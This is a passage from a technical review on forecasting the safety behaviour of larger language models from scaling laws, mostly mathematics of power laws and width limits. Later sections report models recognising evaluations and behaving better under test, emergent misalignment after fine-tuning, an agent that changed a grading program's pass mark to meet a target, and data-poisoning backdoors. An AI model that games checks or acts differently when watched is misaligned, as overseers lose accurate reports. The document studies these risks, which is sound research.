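with every aᵢ positive. On a logarithmic plot, the slope at any size is the local exponent, which is an average of the αᵢ weighted by each term's share of the total. As N grows, the terms with the largest exponents take a larger share, so the average rises. A single power law fitted to small models therefore underestimates every later exponent, and its forecast falls further and further below the true burden.

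One example is B(N) = N^0.5 + 0.01 · N^1.5. Its local exponent is (0.5 + 0.015N)/(1 + 0.01N). The last column shows the forecast of a team that measured the burden only at N = 1 and N = 10.

| N | True burden | Local exponent | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.01 | 0.51 | 1.01 |
| 10 | 3.48 | 0.59 | 3.48 |
| 100 | 20 | 1.00 | 12 |
| 1,000 | 348 | 1.41 | 41 |
| 10,000 | 10,100 | 1.49 | 142 |

The second term makes up 1% of the burden at N = 1, which is too little to notice in experiments as noisy as the pilot. At N = 10,000 it makes up 99%, and the forecast is too low by a factor of 71. The team would also have concluded that the burden grows more slowly than the model, although it grows faster at large sizes.

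The same mathematics applies to quantities that fall with size, and there it makes forecasts too optimistic. Suppose that probe error really followed 0.13 · N^(−0.3) + 0.02, an invented formula in which the error never drops below 0.02. Between 0.5 billion and 72 billion parameters, this stays within 0.006 of the power law that Wu and Wei fitted, so the two would be hard to distinguish using their seven measurements. For a model a hundred times larger than the largest they tested, the power law gives 0.021 and the invented formula gives 0.029. For still larger models, the power law's forecast continues towards zero.

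The proposition covers only positive terms with fixed exponents. If one source of burden levels off or disappears in larger models, a fit on small models can overestimate the exponent at larger sizes. The proposition also doesn't cover behaviour that first appears above some threshold size. Canale recommends reporting the slope between the largest sizes alongside the overall fit, which would reveal a term that has started to matter but not one that is still too small to detect.

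### Deriving an exponent from the data

For the loss, physicists have used simplified models to derive both the exponent and the point where the power law must end. Maloney, Roberts and Sully (2022), in *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, start from the spectrum of natural images and text, meaning their variances along different directions. It follows roughly the same kind of power law as the kernel eigenvalues of Peraza Coppola and colleagues. In their model each input has M hidden components, and the variance of component i is

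λᵢ = λ₁ · i^(−(1+α))

The correct answer for an input is a random weighted sum of all M components. A student model with N features learns from T examples. Each feature is a fixed random mixture of the components, and training adjusts only the weight on each feature. Apart from the missing non-linearity, the student is a very wide network in the lazy regime.

A short calculation shows where the exponent comes from. Suppose the student had captured exactly the N components with the largest variance. Its remaining error would be proportional to the variance of the rest,

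λ_(N+1) + λ_(N+2) + … ≈ λ₁ · N^(−α)/α

so the loss falls as N^(−α), with an exponent that comes directly from the spectrum of the data. Random features are a less efficient way to capture the components. At α = 1 they make the loss about 2.5 times as large but leave its exponent the same.

Maloney and colleagues solved the model without regularization, the penalty on large weights that limits overfitting, and proposed a formula for the regularized case. Zhang (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws From Large-N Field Theory*, solved it with any amount of regularization, using Feynman diagrams. At the best setting, the loss is roughly proportional to

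(1/N + 1/T)^α

There is a correction factor, which equals 1 if α = 1 and approaches 1 when the number of features N and the number of training examples T are very different. With α = 1 and T = 10,000, going from 100 features to 1,000 cuts the loss by a factor of 9.2. The next tenfold increase cuts it by a factor of 5.5, and the one after that by only 1.8. The loss stops following a power law and levels off once there are more features than examples. A team that knew T could predict this plateau from models far too small to show it, but not by fitting a straight line to their losses.

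The solution also shows that the scaling path should include the regularization setting. Without regularization, the loss rises to a sharp peak where N equals T and then falls again. Zhang found that the best setting removes the peak, and that when N and T are far apart, the setting makes little difference unless regularization is too strong. A team that tuned regularization poorly could mistake the peak for a real change in the trend.

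The power law may also end once N and T both exceed M, the number of hidden components. Beyond that point, the loss drops to zero if the training answers are exact. If they contain random errors, it falls as 1/T, whatever the value of α. The theory therefore predicts where the exponent changes, but Maloney and colleagues did not know M for natural language. They suggested that experimenters could estimate it from precise fits of the loss.

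Their model also fails to reproduce one feature of real data. When they passed its inputs through a wide layer of ReLU units, the loss stopped falling once there were more training examples than input variables. On images of handwritten digits with the same number of input variables, the loss kept falling.

### The missing derivation for safety quantities

None of these papers derives the exponent of a safety quantity. Wu and Wei chose a power law because their points lay on a straight line, and Canale assumes power laws and then measures their exponents. Maloney et al. and Zhang derive exponents only for the loss. Fitted safety laws can therefore provide a trend and a record of past forecasting errors, but they give no reason to expect the exponent to stay the same at a hundred times the size.

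The loss may be an unusually easy case for a theory of scaling. Zhang suggests in *Neural Networks, Scaling Laws and Effective Field Theories* that scaling laws do not, to a first approximation, depend on a network's ability to learn features, which would explain why a student with fixed random features reproduces them. Safety probes seem to depend on learned features, since Wu and Wei found that probe error fell as pretraining progressed. A theory of the probes' scaling exponents would therefore have to describe both how pretraining changes the activations and how the probe learns from them.

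Probes still look like the best place to attempt a derivation, because the simpler design is itself a linear model on fixed features. At each model size, a theorist would need to measure how much the activations vary along each of their main directions and how much the safety label depends on that direction. In the solvable model, the answer depends equally on every component, but harmfulness might depend mostly on a few. If those were among the components with the most variance, a probe on a small model would already read them well, and its error would soon stop falling with size. If they were among those with the least, small models would reveal little about how well a probe could do on larger ones. Researchers could make both measurements in the smaller Qwen2.5 models, then check whether they explain why the error falls as N^(−0.16) for policy violations and as N^(−0.41) for harmful requests.

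## The sceptical view that dangerous behaviour need not vary smoothly with size

Sceptics object to trends derived from theory as well as those fitted to data. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of models, that a capability can appear after a small increase in size or training time, in which case trends in smaller models reveal little about larger ones. Sceptics also argue that the theories predict the wrong quantities, and that a more capable model may behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested.

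### A smooth loss can hide abrupt changes

Even a very accurate forecast of the loss can miss a new behaviour. Barez and colleagues cite a model by Michaud and colleagues in which a network learns many separate skills, each abruptly. Suppose that skill number k helps with a share of tokens proportional to k^(−(1+α)), and that the network learns the most common skills first. After it has learned m skills, its remaining loss is proportional to the total share of the others. As in Maloney and colleagues' solvable model, that total falls smoothly, roughly as m^(−α), even though the network learns each skill in one step. With α = 1, learning skill 1,000 lowers the remaining loss by only 0.1%. Bu and colleagues' loss forecast was accurate to within 0.5%, and an error of that size could hide the arrival of several such skills, including one that makes a dangerous behaviour possible.

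Something similar happens in real training runs. Barez and colleagues describe small language models that became much better at using earlier parts of a text between roughly 2.5 billion and 5 billion training tokens, while the loss curve showed only a small bump.

This argument counts against relying on the loss, but not against Canale's or Wu and Wei's approach of measuring a safety quantity directly. That approach has a different weakness, since the safety quantity can change abruptly.

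### Twenty steps in a row

Suppose a harmful task takes 20 steps and fails if any step fails. If each step succeeds independently with probability p, the whole task succeeds with probability p²⁰, which is 1% for p = 0.8, 12% for p = 0.9 and 82% for p = 0.99. The table below uses an invented power law in which the error per step halves with every tenfold increase in model size.

| Parameters | Error per step | Success on the whole task |
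|---|---|---|
| 0.1 billion | 40% | 0.004% |
| 1 billion | 20% | 1.2% |
| 10 billion | 10% | 12% |
| 100 billion | 5% | 36% |
| 1,000 billion | 2.5% | 60% |

A team that ran the task 1,000 times on the smallest model would almost certainly see no successes. A power law fitted to the first two success rates would not help either, since it predicts a success rate of over 300% at 10 billion parameters.

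In 2022 Wei and colleagues described abilities that were absent in small models and appeared suddenly in larger ones, and called them emergent. Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that these jumps came from the scoring and that the models themselves improved steadily. Exact-match scoring, for example, gives no credit for an answer that is nearly right, so a score can jump while the probability of the correct answer rises smoothly. Barez and colleagues conclude that scoring explains some of the reported jumps but not all. Later studies found sharp changes in continuous measures, in the loss on individual examples and in internal representations.

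Where Schaeffer and colleagues are right, a practical remedy is to measure the underlying quantity. A team that measured per-step error rates of 40% and 20% on the two smallest models could predict a rate of 10% at 10 billion parameters, and from that a success rate of 12%.

But this works only if the team knows how the steps combine before any model can do the whole task. The formula p²⁰ assumes that errors are independent. With p = 0.9, a 20-step attempt contains two errors on average. At that same error rate, no attempt would succeed if each had exactly two errors, but 90% would succeed if all the errors fell in the same tenth of attempts. For many behaviours of concern, nobody knows what the steps are. When researchers fine-tune a model on insecure code and find that it gives harmful advice, for example, they have no list of steps whose success rates they could have tracked in a smaller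 model.

Forecasting has made some progress. Barez and colleagues describe work by Snell and colleagues, who made a capability appear in smaller models by fine-tuning them on the target task. By fitting how this shift depended on the amount of fine-tuning data, they could predict whether the capability would have emerged in models trained with up to four times as much compute. For grokking, researchers have found internal measures that rise gradually before the network suddenly generalizes. They derived these measures by reverse-engineering the trained network, then applied them to earlier stages of training. According to Barez and colleagues, nearly all evidence for early warnings of this kind is retrospective.

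### Different outcomes from the same recipe

Random variation between training runs may also explain abrupt jumps. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) found that at a given size, some random seeds can produce a model with a capability and others a model without it, with few in between. As size increases, the share of seeds that succeed rises continuously. A researcher who trains one model at each size may therefore see either a smooth trend or a sudden jump, depending on the seeds. The pattern appeared in multiple-choice questions, in grammar and in synthetic tasks that required generalizing to longer inputs. It persisted with a continuous loss as the measure, so scoring alone can't explain it.

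*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) examined ten training runs at each of five model sizes between 14 million and 410 million parameters. It traced sudden, random improvements during training to the moment a model learned an attention pattern the task required.

A team may have to train many small models to detect a capability that appears in only some seeds. Suppose that 10% of seeds at 1 billion parameters produce a dangerous capability. A team that trains one model has a 90% chance of missing it, and a team that trains ten still has a 35% chance. It takes 22 models to bring the chance below 10%. With enough runs at several sizes, the team could fit the share of seeds that produce the capability, which does vary smoothly with size, and use it to forecast the probability that a single large model will have the capability.

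Bordelon and Pehlevan's theory also fits poorly with cases where some networks of a given size have a capability in full and others lack it. In the theory, networks trained by the same recipe cluster more tightly around one solution as they get wider, so its estimate of the spread between networks would be misleading in such cases.

### Models that recognise a test

So far, the arguments assume that a test shows how a model behaves in real use. Suppose instead that a model behaves harmfully at rate r in real use, recognises a test with probability q, and always behaves well when it does. The measured rate is then

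measured rate = r · (1 − q)

If r rises from 2% to 4% to 8% over three model sizes while q rises from 10% to 50% to 90%, the measured rates are 1.8%, 2.0% and 0.8%. The harmful behaviour has become four times as common, but a curve fitted to the test results would show it declining.

Developers and evaluators already encounter this problem. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark for test recognition, cites evidence that Claude 3.7 Sonnet spontaneously reasoned about being in an alignment evaluation. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model it was testing appeared to recognise the evaluation.

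If recognition of tests followed a known trend with size, a team might correct for it. Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) reported such a trend in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*. They built probes that separate test prompts from ordinary ones and applied them to 15 models with 0.27 billion to 70 billion parameters. They found a stronger signal in larger models and described the trend as a power law. But the trend did not hold for the Qwen models, which they left out of the main analysis, citing suspected contamination of the training data with test material.

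*Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) used the same kind of probe on more model sizes within each family. The table gives the best score from any layer, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The last column shows how often the model was right when asked whether a prompt came from a test or from real use.

| Model | Probe score | Model's own answers correct |
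|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion | 0.71 | 56% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 0.79 | 49% |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion | 0.79 | 48% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 0.69 | 59% |
| Qwen 2.5, 14 billion | 0.75 | 62% |
| Qwen 2.5, 32 billion | 0.73 | 59% |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 0.76 | 77% |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 0.66 | 61% |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion | 0.59 | 51% |

With 400 test prompts, chance could move each probe score by about 0.05 in either direction. The drop between the 3-billion and 7-billion Qwen models is probably real, but the partial recovery after it may be due to chance. The decline in Gemma 2 appears in both columns. Manek also checked whether the models had memorized the test prompts and found no sign of it, which weakens the case for leaving Qwen out.

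The Qwen results also show that an internal observable can differ from behaviour. The two models with the highest probe scores did no better than guessing when asked directly. The best layer for the probe also differed between models. It was near the end of the network in those two models, but among the first few layers in the 14-billion- and 32-billion-parameter models. A team that chose a layer using a small model might therefore probe a poor layer in a large one.

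In the broadest survey of open models, *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) found that the ability to tell test transcripts from real ones improved only weakly with size. They tested 37 models with 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. On the same 0.5-to-1 scale, scores rose by only about 0.07 for each tenfold increase in size. Models with 2 billion parameters or fewer were close to chance, and the best model scored 0.71, compared with 0.82 for people. Within a family, instruction tuning added 0.05 to 0.17, so it could matter as much as a hundredfold increase in size. The effect of explicit reasoning is less clear. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) found that reasoning versions of two large Qwen3 models recognised tests more often than the instruction-tuned versions, by 31 percentage points at 80 billion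 parameters and 9 at 235 billion. Nayan and colleagues found no reliable gain from reasoning in smaller Qwen3 models.

Some of this apparent recognition is only sensitivity to formatting. When Nayan and colleagues used prompts that separated a benchmark's typical format from its purpose, the score of the instruction-tuned 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model fell from 0.68 to 0.51. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, report that smaller models rely on format while larger ones often reason about the context. If so, a team could stop a small model from recognising its tests by changing their layout, but a larger model might still recognise them. However, Singh and Chaudhary only studied models with up to about 14 billion parameters.

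The size of recognition's effect on behaviour is also uncertain. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises conflicting results. In one study, researchers changed safety-relevant behaviour by altering models' internal awareness of being tested, but the size and direction of the effect varied between models. In another, adding or removing a model's explicit statements about being tested had at most small effects on its answers. Nayan and colleagues told 35 models that a grader would assess their responses, and average compliance with harmful requests fell from 18.0% to 13.2%. When they told the models the situation was real, compliance fell to 12.2%. Models that behaved well only under test would have become more compliant in the second case. The formula r · (1 − q) therefore looks too simple for current open models. To correct a measured rate, a team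 would need to estimate both recognition and its effect on behaviour at each size.

### Harmful behaviour by model size

Several studies have compared harmful behaviour across model sizes. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code. Both copies completed 240 neutral sentence openings three times each, and an AI judge scored the completions from 0 to 10 for alignment. The difference between the two copies' average scores measures how much misalignment insecure code causes beyond the effect of fine-tuning in general.

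Across the 12 open models and GPT-4o, the gap correlated with parameter count at r = 0.67. GPT-4o's size, 200 billion parameters, is an outside estimate. The gap was close to zero in the smallest models and 3.7 points in the largest, DeepSeek-V3.1. In one 20-billion-parameter model it was reversed, with the insecure-code copy scoring about 1 point better. The correlation depends mainly on the largest models, so it gives little support to a smooth trend among the smaller ones. Chance also affected the results, since three models became significantly misaligned on only one of two random seeds.

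Schreiber and Goldstein suggest that this kind of misalignment appears above a threshold. But in their second experiment, all 12 models fine-tuned on reckless medical advice became misaligned, and the correlation between misalignment and size rose to 0.90. Size alone therefore doesn't set the threshold, because different training data produced misalignment in smaller models too. This partly supports the advice to look for a more sensitive measure, since the trend with size was much clearer with medical advice than with insecure code. But medical advice overlaps with the test questions about harm and safety, so the two experiments may not measure the same kind of generalization.

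Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) report a clearer trend in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*. In recursive self-distillation, a model repeatedly learns to imitate the answers it gives when it has some extra context. They used a harmless one-word cue as the context and trained on a few harmful requests that the models initially refused or answered safely. They then measured compliance with other harmful requests in six Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters. They report that the change in compliance increased steadily with model size. Compliance fell in the smallest model, while in the largest it rose by 64 percentage points on one benchmark and 65 on another.

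The trend probably can't continue much further, because the measure was already near its ceiling in the main experiment. Compliance in the 14-billion-parameter model rose from 31% to 97% on the first benchmark, a slightly larger rise than in the 32-billion-parameter model. Smaller models also tended to start out more compliant, which left them less room to get worse. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that larger models respond more strongly to the cue and that repeated training amplifies the difference. If they are right, a team could measure the response to the cue before training and use it as the underlying quantity.

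Other comparisons differ even in direction. Li, Fung and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, gave AI agents 40 workplace scenarios in which they could meet a performance target by breaking a rule. Each scenario had two versions, one that demanded the result and one that only encouraged it, for a total of 80 cases per model.

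| Change in size | Safe to unsafe | Unsafe to safe | Same outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss, 20 billion to 120 billion | 10 (12.5%) | 4 (5.0%) | 66 (82.5%) |
| Qwen3.6, 27 billion to the much larger Max-Preview | 1 (1.2%) | 13 (16.2%) | 66 (82.5%) |

If size made no difference and all 80 cases were independent, a split at least as uneven as 10 to 4 would occur about 18% of the time, and one at least as uneven as 13 to 1 about 0.2% of the time. The improvement in Qwen3.6 is therefore much better established than the decline in gpt-oss. Both probabilities are somewhat too low because the two versions of each scenario are similar, so the cases are not fully independent.

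The individual cases suggest how greater capability could make a model either safer or less safe. In one scenario, an agent had to report a pass rate of at least 85% for a group of students. The smaller gpt-oss model ran the grading program and reported the true rate of 71%. The larger one read the program's code, found that it could change the pass mark, and lowered it until 100% passed. In a medical scenario, the smaller Qwen3.6 model chose only cheap tests to meet a cost target. The larger one recognised a possible surgical emergency and ordered a scan, although this missed the target. In both scenarios, the larger model noticed something that the smaller one had missed or dismissed, and whether it was safer depended on how it used that information.

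*What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (Li, Zhen and colleagues, 2026) found no general relationship between size and resistance to attacks in 32 open models with between 3 billion and 235 billion parameters. Larger models were more vulnerable in the GPT-OSS, Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek-R1-Distilled families and less vulnerable in the Gemma family, though the Gemma trend is based on only two models. Post-training differs between models in many families, so the study does not isolate the effect of size.

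### A number that stays nearly constant

One safety-relevant quantity, the number of documents needed to poison a model, has stayed nearly constant across the model sizes tested. In data poisoning, an attacker adds documents to a model's training data to implant a hidden behaviour. Researchers had often assumed that the attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models harder to poison because they train on more text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by pretraining 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, using three random seeds for each setting. A few hundred documents were enough at every size, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest.

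Souly and colleagues do not derive this result. They point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which could offset the dilution, and suggest that a model needs a certain number of training steps on poisoned data. The kernel theory from earlier may offer a more exact explanation. In Peraza Coppola and colleagues' formula, a network trained on P examples learns a share λ / (λ + κ/P) of a pattern with eigenvalue λ. Suppose the pattern occurs only in m poisoned documents and has little in common with the rest of the data. Its eigenvalue is then roughly proportional to the documents' share of the dataset, so λ = s · m/P for some constant s, and the formula becomes

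share learned = s·m / (s·m + κ)

The size of the dataset cancels out, leaving only the number of poisoned documents. This is close to what Souly and colleagues observed, but it is an explanation after the fact. It assumes that the kernel is frozen and that s and κ stay the same as the model grows. It also predicts a gradual effect, in which doubling m from the halfway point raises the share learned from 50% to 67%. In the experiments, cutting the number of poisoned documents by more than half left no clear effect, which suggests a sharper threshold. The formula also ignores the order of training, but in some of the experiments further training on clean data slowly weakened the implanted behaviour.

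A theorist could test the explanation by measuring s and κ in small models and predicting how many poisoned documents a new behaviour would require. That would be a stronger test than fitting the existing results, since the number may differ between behaviours. Souly and colleagues' pretraining experiments implanted simple behaviours, such as producing gibberish. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) found that a more complex behaviour barely appeared in a 4-billion-parameter model, even with considerably more poisoned documents.

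## Do trained networks stay close to the large-width limit?

The kernel explanation of the data-poisoning results assumes a frozen kernel. More generally, a forecast in powers of 1/n works only if the trained network is close to an infinite-width limit, either the lazy limit or the one in which the network still learns features. Few researchers dispute that, before training, the signals entering a layer's units are nearly Gaussian if L/n is small. Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023) saw this in both image and language models in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*. Researchers disagree about how long a network of a given width stays close to its limit during training.

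### How training breaks the expansion around the lazy limit

Trained networks leave the lazy regime. In Vyas and colleagues' image models, the signals in the final block were no longer Gaussian after training. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Relative Generalization Invariance of LLM Pretraining* that both the parameters and hidden representations of GPT-style language models had moved far from their starting values.

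A theorist can try to treat this movement as a correction to the lazy limit. The linear network solved earlier shows where that fails. With a target of size 1 and feature learning of strength γ₀, its feature kernel ends at a strength of √(1 + γ₀²). Expanding this around the lazy limit gives

1 + γ₀²/2 − γ₀⁴/8 + …

| γ₀ | Exact strength | One correction | Two corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.005 | 1.005 | 1.005 |
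| 0.5 | 1.118 | 1.125 | 1.117 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 1.50 | 1.38 |
| 3 | 3.16 | 5.50 | −4.63 |

The series converges only up to γ₀ = 1, the muP value. At γ₀ = 3, the second correction gives a negative strength, which is impossible, and adding more terms makes the result worse.

Bordelon and Pehlevan warn that leading-order corrections can give wrong predictions when feature learning is very strong, and they cite two earlier studies. In one, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues analysed deep linear networks trained on P examples. *The Onset of Variance-Limited Behavior for Networks* (Atanasov, Bordelon and colleagues, 2022) reports their result that the benefit of feature learning is of order (P/n)² when P/n is small. A calculation that stops at first order would therefore find no benefit. The other study, by Lewkowycz and colleagues, concerns large learning rates.

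The amount of data also affects how far the kernel moves. *Critical feature learning in deep neural networks* (Fischer, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) studies Bayesian networks, which weight each setting of the parameters by how well it fits the data. The data pull the kernel towards the target with a strength proportional to the number of training examples, P, while the initial distribution of weights holds it back with a strength proportional to the width, n. The kernel therefore freezes if only the width grows, but keeps adapting at any width if P and n grow together. So a team that makes a model ten times wider and trains it on ten times as much data can't assume that the model is closer to the lazy limit.

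### The catapult effect and the edge of stability

Large learning rates cause another kind of departure from the large-width limit. Let λ be the sharpness, the curvature of the loss in its most curved direction. Near a minimum, a training step with learning rate η multiplies the error in that direction by 1 − ηλ. Training is stable only if η is below 2/λ, because above that the error changes sign and grows with each step. In the lazy limit with a squared-error loss, λ never changes, so a learning rate above 2/λ makes training diverge.

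A finite network can recover from such a learning rate. Lewkowycz and colleagues called this the catapult effect, and Atanasov, Meterez and colleagues (2024), in *The Optimization Landscape of SGD Across the Feature Learning Strength*, derive it in a similar two-layer linear network. With neural tangent scaling, a large error e changes the sharpness in one step by about

(η·e²/n) · (ηλ − 4)

If ηλ is between 2 and 4, the error grows while the sharpness falls. Because of the factor 1/n, the error has to reach about √n before the sharpness falls by much. Starting from an error of 1 at ηλ = 3, this takes about 7 steps at width 10,000 and 10 at width 1,000,000. Once the sharpness is below 2/η, the error shrinks and training converges.

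A wider network takes slightly longer to recover, but its sharpness still has to fall from 3/η to below 2/η. The total change doesn't shrink as 1/n, so a small correction to the lazy limit can't describe it. The feature-learning limit describes it better, since catapults can occur under muP even at infinite width, as Atanasov, Meterez and colleagues note. In their experiments, catapults appeared when feature learning was weak and disappeared when it was strong.

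Simon and colleagues count the edge of stability, in which sharpness rises to about 2/η, among their simple laws. A frozen kernel can't produce this rise. In Atanasov, Meterez and colleagues' experiments with squared error, sharpness stayed constant in lazy networks but grew to about 2/η in networks with strong feature learning during the first large drop in loss. Vyas and colleagues found similar sharpness curves at different widths under muP, but they followed them for only a few hundred steps.

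Many developers use the standard parametrization instead of muP and tune its single learning rate at each size. In theory, this rate has to shrink as 1/n to keep the outputs stable, which leads to the fixed kernel that Yang and Hu described. In practice, the best learning rate often shrinks only as about 1/√n, and the features do change. Haas, Bordt and colleagues (2025) showed in *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling* that catapults alone can't explain this. They attribute it to the cross-entropy loss used for language models, which depends on the outputs only through probabilities. Under this loss, the logits (the raw scores the network converts into probabilities) can grow without destabilising training.

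When a plain network of width n trains for a fixed number of steps with a learning rate proportional to 1/√n, its logits provably grow as √n while its internal activations stay stable. A hundredfold increase in width would make the logits ten times as large. When a model chooses between two answers, a logit lead of 2 gives the preferred one a probability of 88%, and a lead of 20 gives it more than 99.9999%. The results of a monitor that reads internal activations might therefore converge as the model widens, while those of a monitor that relies on output probabilities would not.

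### The main test across widths

Vyas and colleagues ran the most direct test of the feature-learning limit. They trained networks of many widths under muP and compared them throughout training. In the main experiments the networks saw little or no repeated data, as in most language-model pretraining. The image models were ResNet-18s, where width means the number of channels in a layer.

| Task | Network | Training | Width needed for consistent behaviour |
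|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-5m (5 million small images) | ResNet-18 | one pass | about 128 |
| ImageNet (about 1 million photographs) | ResNet-18 | four passes, with heavily altered copies | about 512 |
| Wikitext-103 (Wikipedia articles) | 4-layer transformer | one pass | about 4,000 |

All three widths are within the range that developers use, and GPT-3 had a width of 12,288.

Wide networks were similar in much more than their average loss. They assigned the correct answer similar logits on individual test images and hidden words. Their feature kernels were also similar, and so were the transformers' attention matrices, which record how much each token draws on the others. In the image models, the distribution of signals in the final block was far from Gaussian after training but nearly the same at every width. With a high learning rate and small batches, even the early jumps in loss between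 batches coincided across widths.

This consistency depended on muP. In another experiment, Vyas and colleagues set up image networks so that muP and neural tangent scaling coincided at width 128. Under neural tangent scaling, wider networks learned more slowly and their kernels became less aligned with the task. Their behavior would also become consistent across widths, but only at much greater widths.

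No one can train an infinitely wide network, so Vyas and colleagues used the widest network in each series as a stand-in. This makes the other networks look closer to the limit than they are. If a network's true distance from the limit shrinks as 1/n, a network half as wide as the widest appears to be only half as far from the limit as it really is. If the distance shrinks as 1/√n, it appears to be only 29% as far. Vyas and colleagues also compared each width with the next and found that the differences kept shrinking, which supports convergence but leaves the remaining distance uncertain.

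On ImageNet and Wikitext-103, narrow networks matched wider ones early in training and then fell behind, and the wider the network, the longer it kept up. GPT-2-style models trained on 2.5 billion tokens of web text showed the same pattern in their loss curves. The Beam model's pretraining used about 9,500 times as many tokens, so a network wide enough to keep up in these experiments might still fall behind over a full pretraining run.

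Nobody appears to have repeated the whole comparison on larger language models. In the closest later work, Zhang and colleagues trained models with 124 million to 4.5 billion parameters and compared how each model's loss varies from token to token. For example, if one model has losses of 2.0 and 3.5 on two tokens and another has losses of 1.8 and 3.3, the second is better overall but the difference between the tokens is the same. They found that these differences stayed nearly the same across six training algorithms and moderate changes in architecture, but could change when models were trained on data from a different source.

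The pattern also persisted in a model too narrow for the feature-learning limit to describe. Two models of different sizes can therefore agree on a quantity even if one is far from the limit. This is encouraging for extrapolation in general, but it makes agreement between sizes weak evidence for the theory.

### Bias and variance of narrow networks

Vyas and colleagues used ensembles to split the disadvantage of narrow networks into two parts, variance and bias. An ensemble averages the outputs of several networks that start from different random weights and train on the same data in the same order. The variance is the improvement from a single network to the ensemble, and the bias is the remaining gap between the ensemble and an infinitely wide network. For example, if one narrow network has a loss of 3.30, an ensemble of them has 3.25, and the infinite-width limit is 3.00, then the variance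 is 0.05 and the bias is 0.25.

In the experiments without heavy data reuse, the bias of narrow networks was much larger than their variance, and the bias was larger on harder tasks. A single wide network did better than an ensemble of narrow ones. On ImageNet, ensembles of more than three networks performed about the same as ensembles of three, so the gap was not simply due to the ensembles being too small.

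This is a problem for any team that estimates its forecasting error by retraining a small model from several random starts. The spread between those models reflects the variance but not the bias, which they all share. In the invented example, the team would see differences that correspond to 0.05 and miss the other 0.25. To detect the bias, it has to train models of several widths.

Vyas and colleagues traced the bias to the kernel. For a lazy network that trains on fresh data, the loss is approximately a sum over patterns,

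loss = c₁²e^(−2λ₁t) + c₂²e^(−2λ₂t) + …

where t is training time, cₖ is the amount of pattern k in the target, and λₖ is the rate at which the network learns it. Width barely changed the rates λₖ. But in narrow networks the patterns themselves were slightly different, so that more of the target fell into patterns that the network learned slowly. The final kernels of the ResNets trained on CIFAR-5m showed the same effect.

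An invented example with two patterns, learned at rates of 1 and 0.1, shows why the gap grows. A wide and a narrow network both start with a loss of 1, and the fast pattern accounts for 90% of it in the wide network and 85% in the narrow one. At t = 1 the wide network's loss is 0.204 and the narrow network's is 0.238, which is 17% higher. At t = 10 the losses are 0.0135 and 0.0203, a difference of 50%. Agreement between widths early in training is therefore poor evidence that they will agree later.

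Longer training can also cancel the benefit of greater width. If finite width n lowers the rate at which a network learns some pattern by c/n, the remaining error after time t is e^(ct/n) times its value in the limit. This factor depends only on t/n, so a network that is ten times wider and trains for ten times as long is no closer to its limit, in relative terms, than the smaller one. Vyas and colleagues limit their claim to a fixed training time and leave open what happens when width and training time grow together.

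### The exponent late in training

The theory of corrections around the feature-learning limit predicts that the excess loss falls as 1/n. Vyas and colleagues tested this after two passes through ImageNet and one through Wikitext-103, by fitting

loss = D + C · n^(−β)

where D is the loss at infinite width. The fits were excellent, with R² above 0.99, which is good evidence that a limit exists. But β differed between the two tasks and was significantly different from 1 in both. Vyas and colleagues conclude that an expansion around the limit doesn't describe models well late in training.

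Assuming the wrong exponent can make a forecast inaccurate. Suppose the true loss at width n is 3 + 10/√n, so it is 3.50 at width 400 and 3.25 at width 1,600. A team that fits a 1/n correction to these two points would calculate an infinite-width loss of 3.17 and predict 3.18 at width 10,000. The true loss there would be 3.10, which is below the team's infinite-width estimate. The team could have found the mistake by testing a third width, such as 6,400, where it would have predicted 3.19 and measured 3.13.

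The theory could still be right about extremely wide networks, where a 1/n term may eventually dominate. Its series assumes that width grows while training time stays fixed. For a given training run, the widths developers use may be too small for the first term to be enough.

### Repeated data and the onset of finite-width effects

Networks of different widths diverge more when they train repeatedly on the same data. When Vyas and colleagues trained repeatedly on 200,000 images, the test loss converged as width increased, but the training loss had not converged even at the largest widths they tried. The training losses were close to zero, so the differences were large only on a logarithmic scale. With a smaller dataset in which half the labels were wrong, some ensembles of narrow networks did better on test images than ensembles of wide ones. For another image model, the loss curves for different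 widths separated sharply after about five passes through ImageNet. Fine-tuning often repeats a small dataset, so agreement between widths in pretraining may not carry over to it.

Atanasov, Bordelon and colleagues had earlier studied how much training data it takes for finite width to matter. They trained ReLU networks to fit polynomials, using 20 random datasets and 20 random initializations for each setting. They defined the onset as the number of examples at which half the test error came from variance between initializations. For a network of width about 1,000, surprisingly few examples were enough. The onset grew only as the square root of width, so a network a hundred times wider needed about ten times as many examples to reach it.

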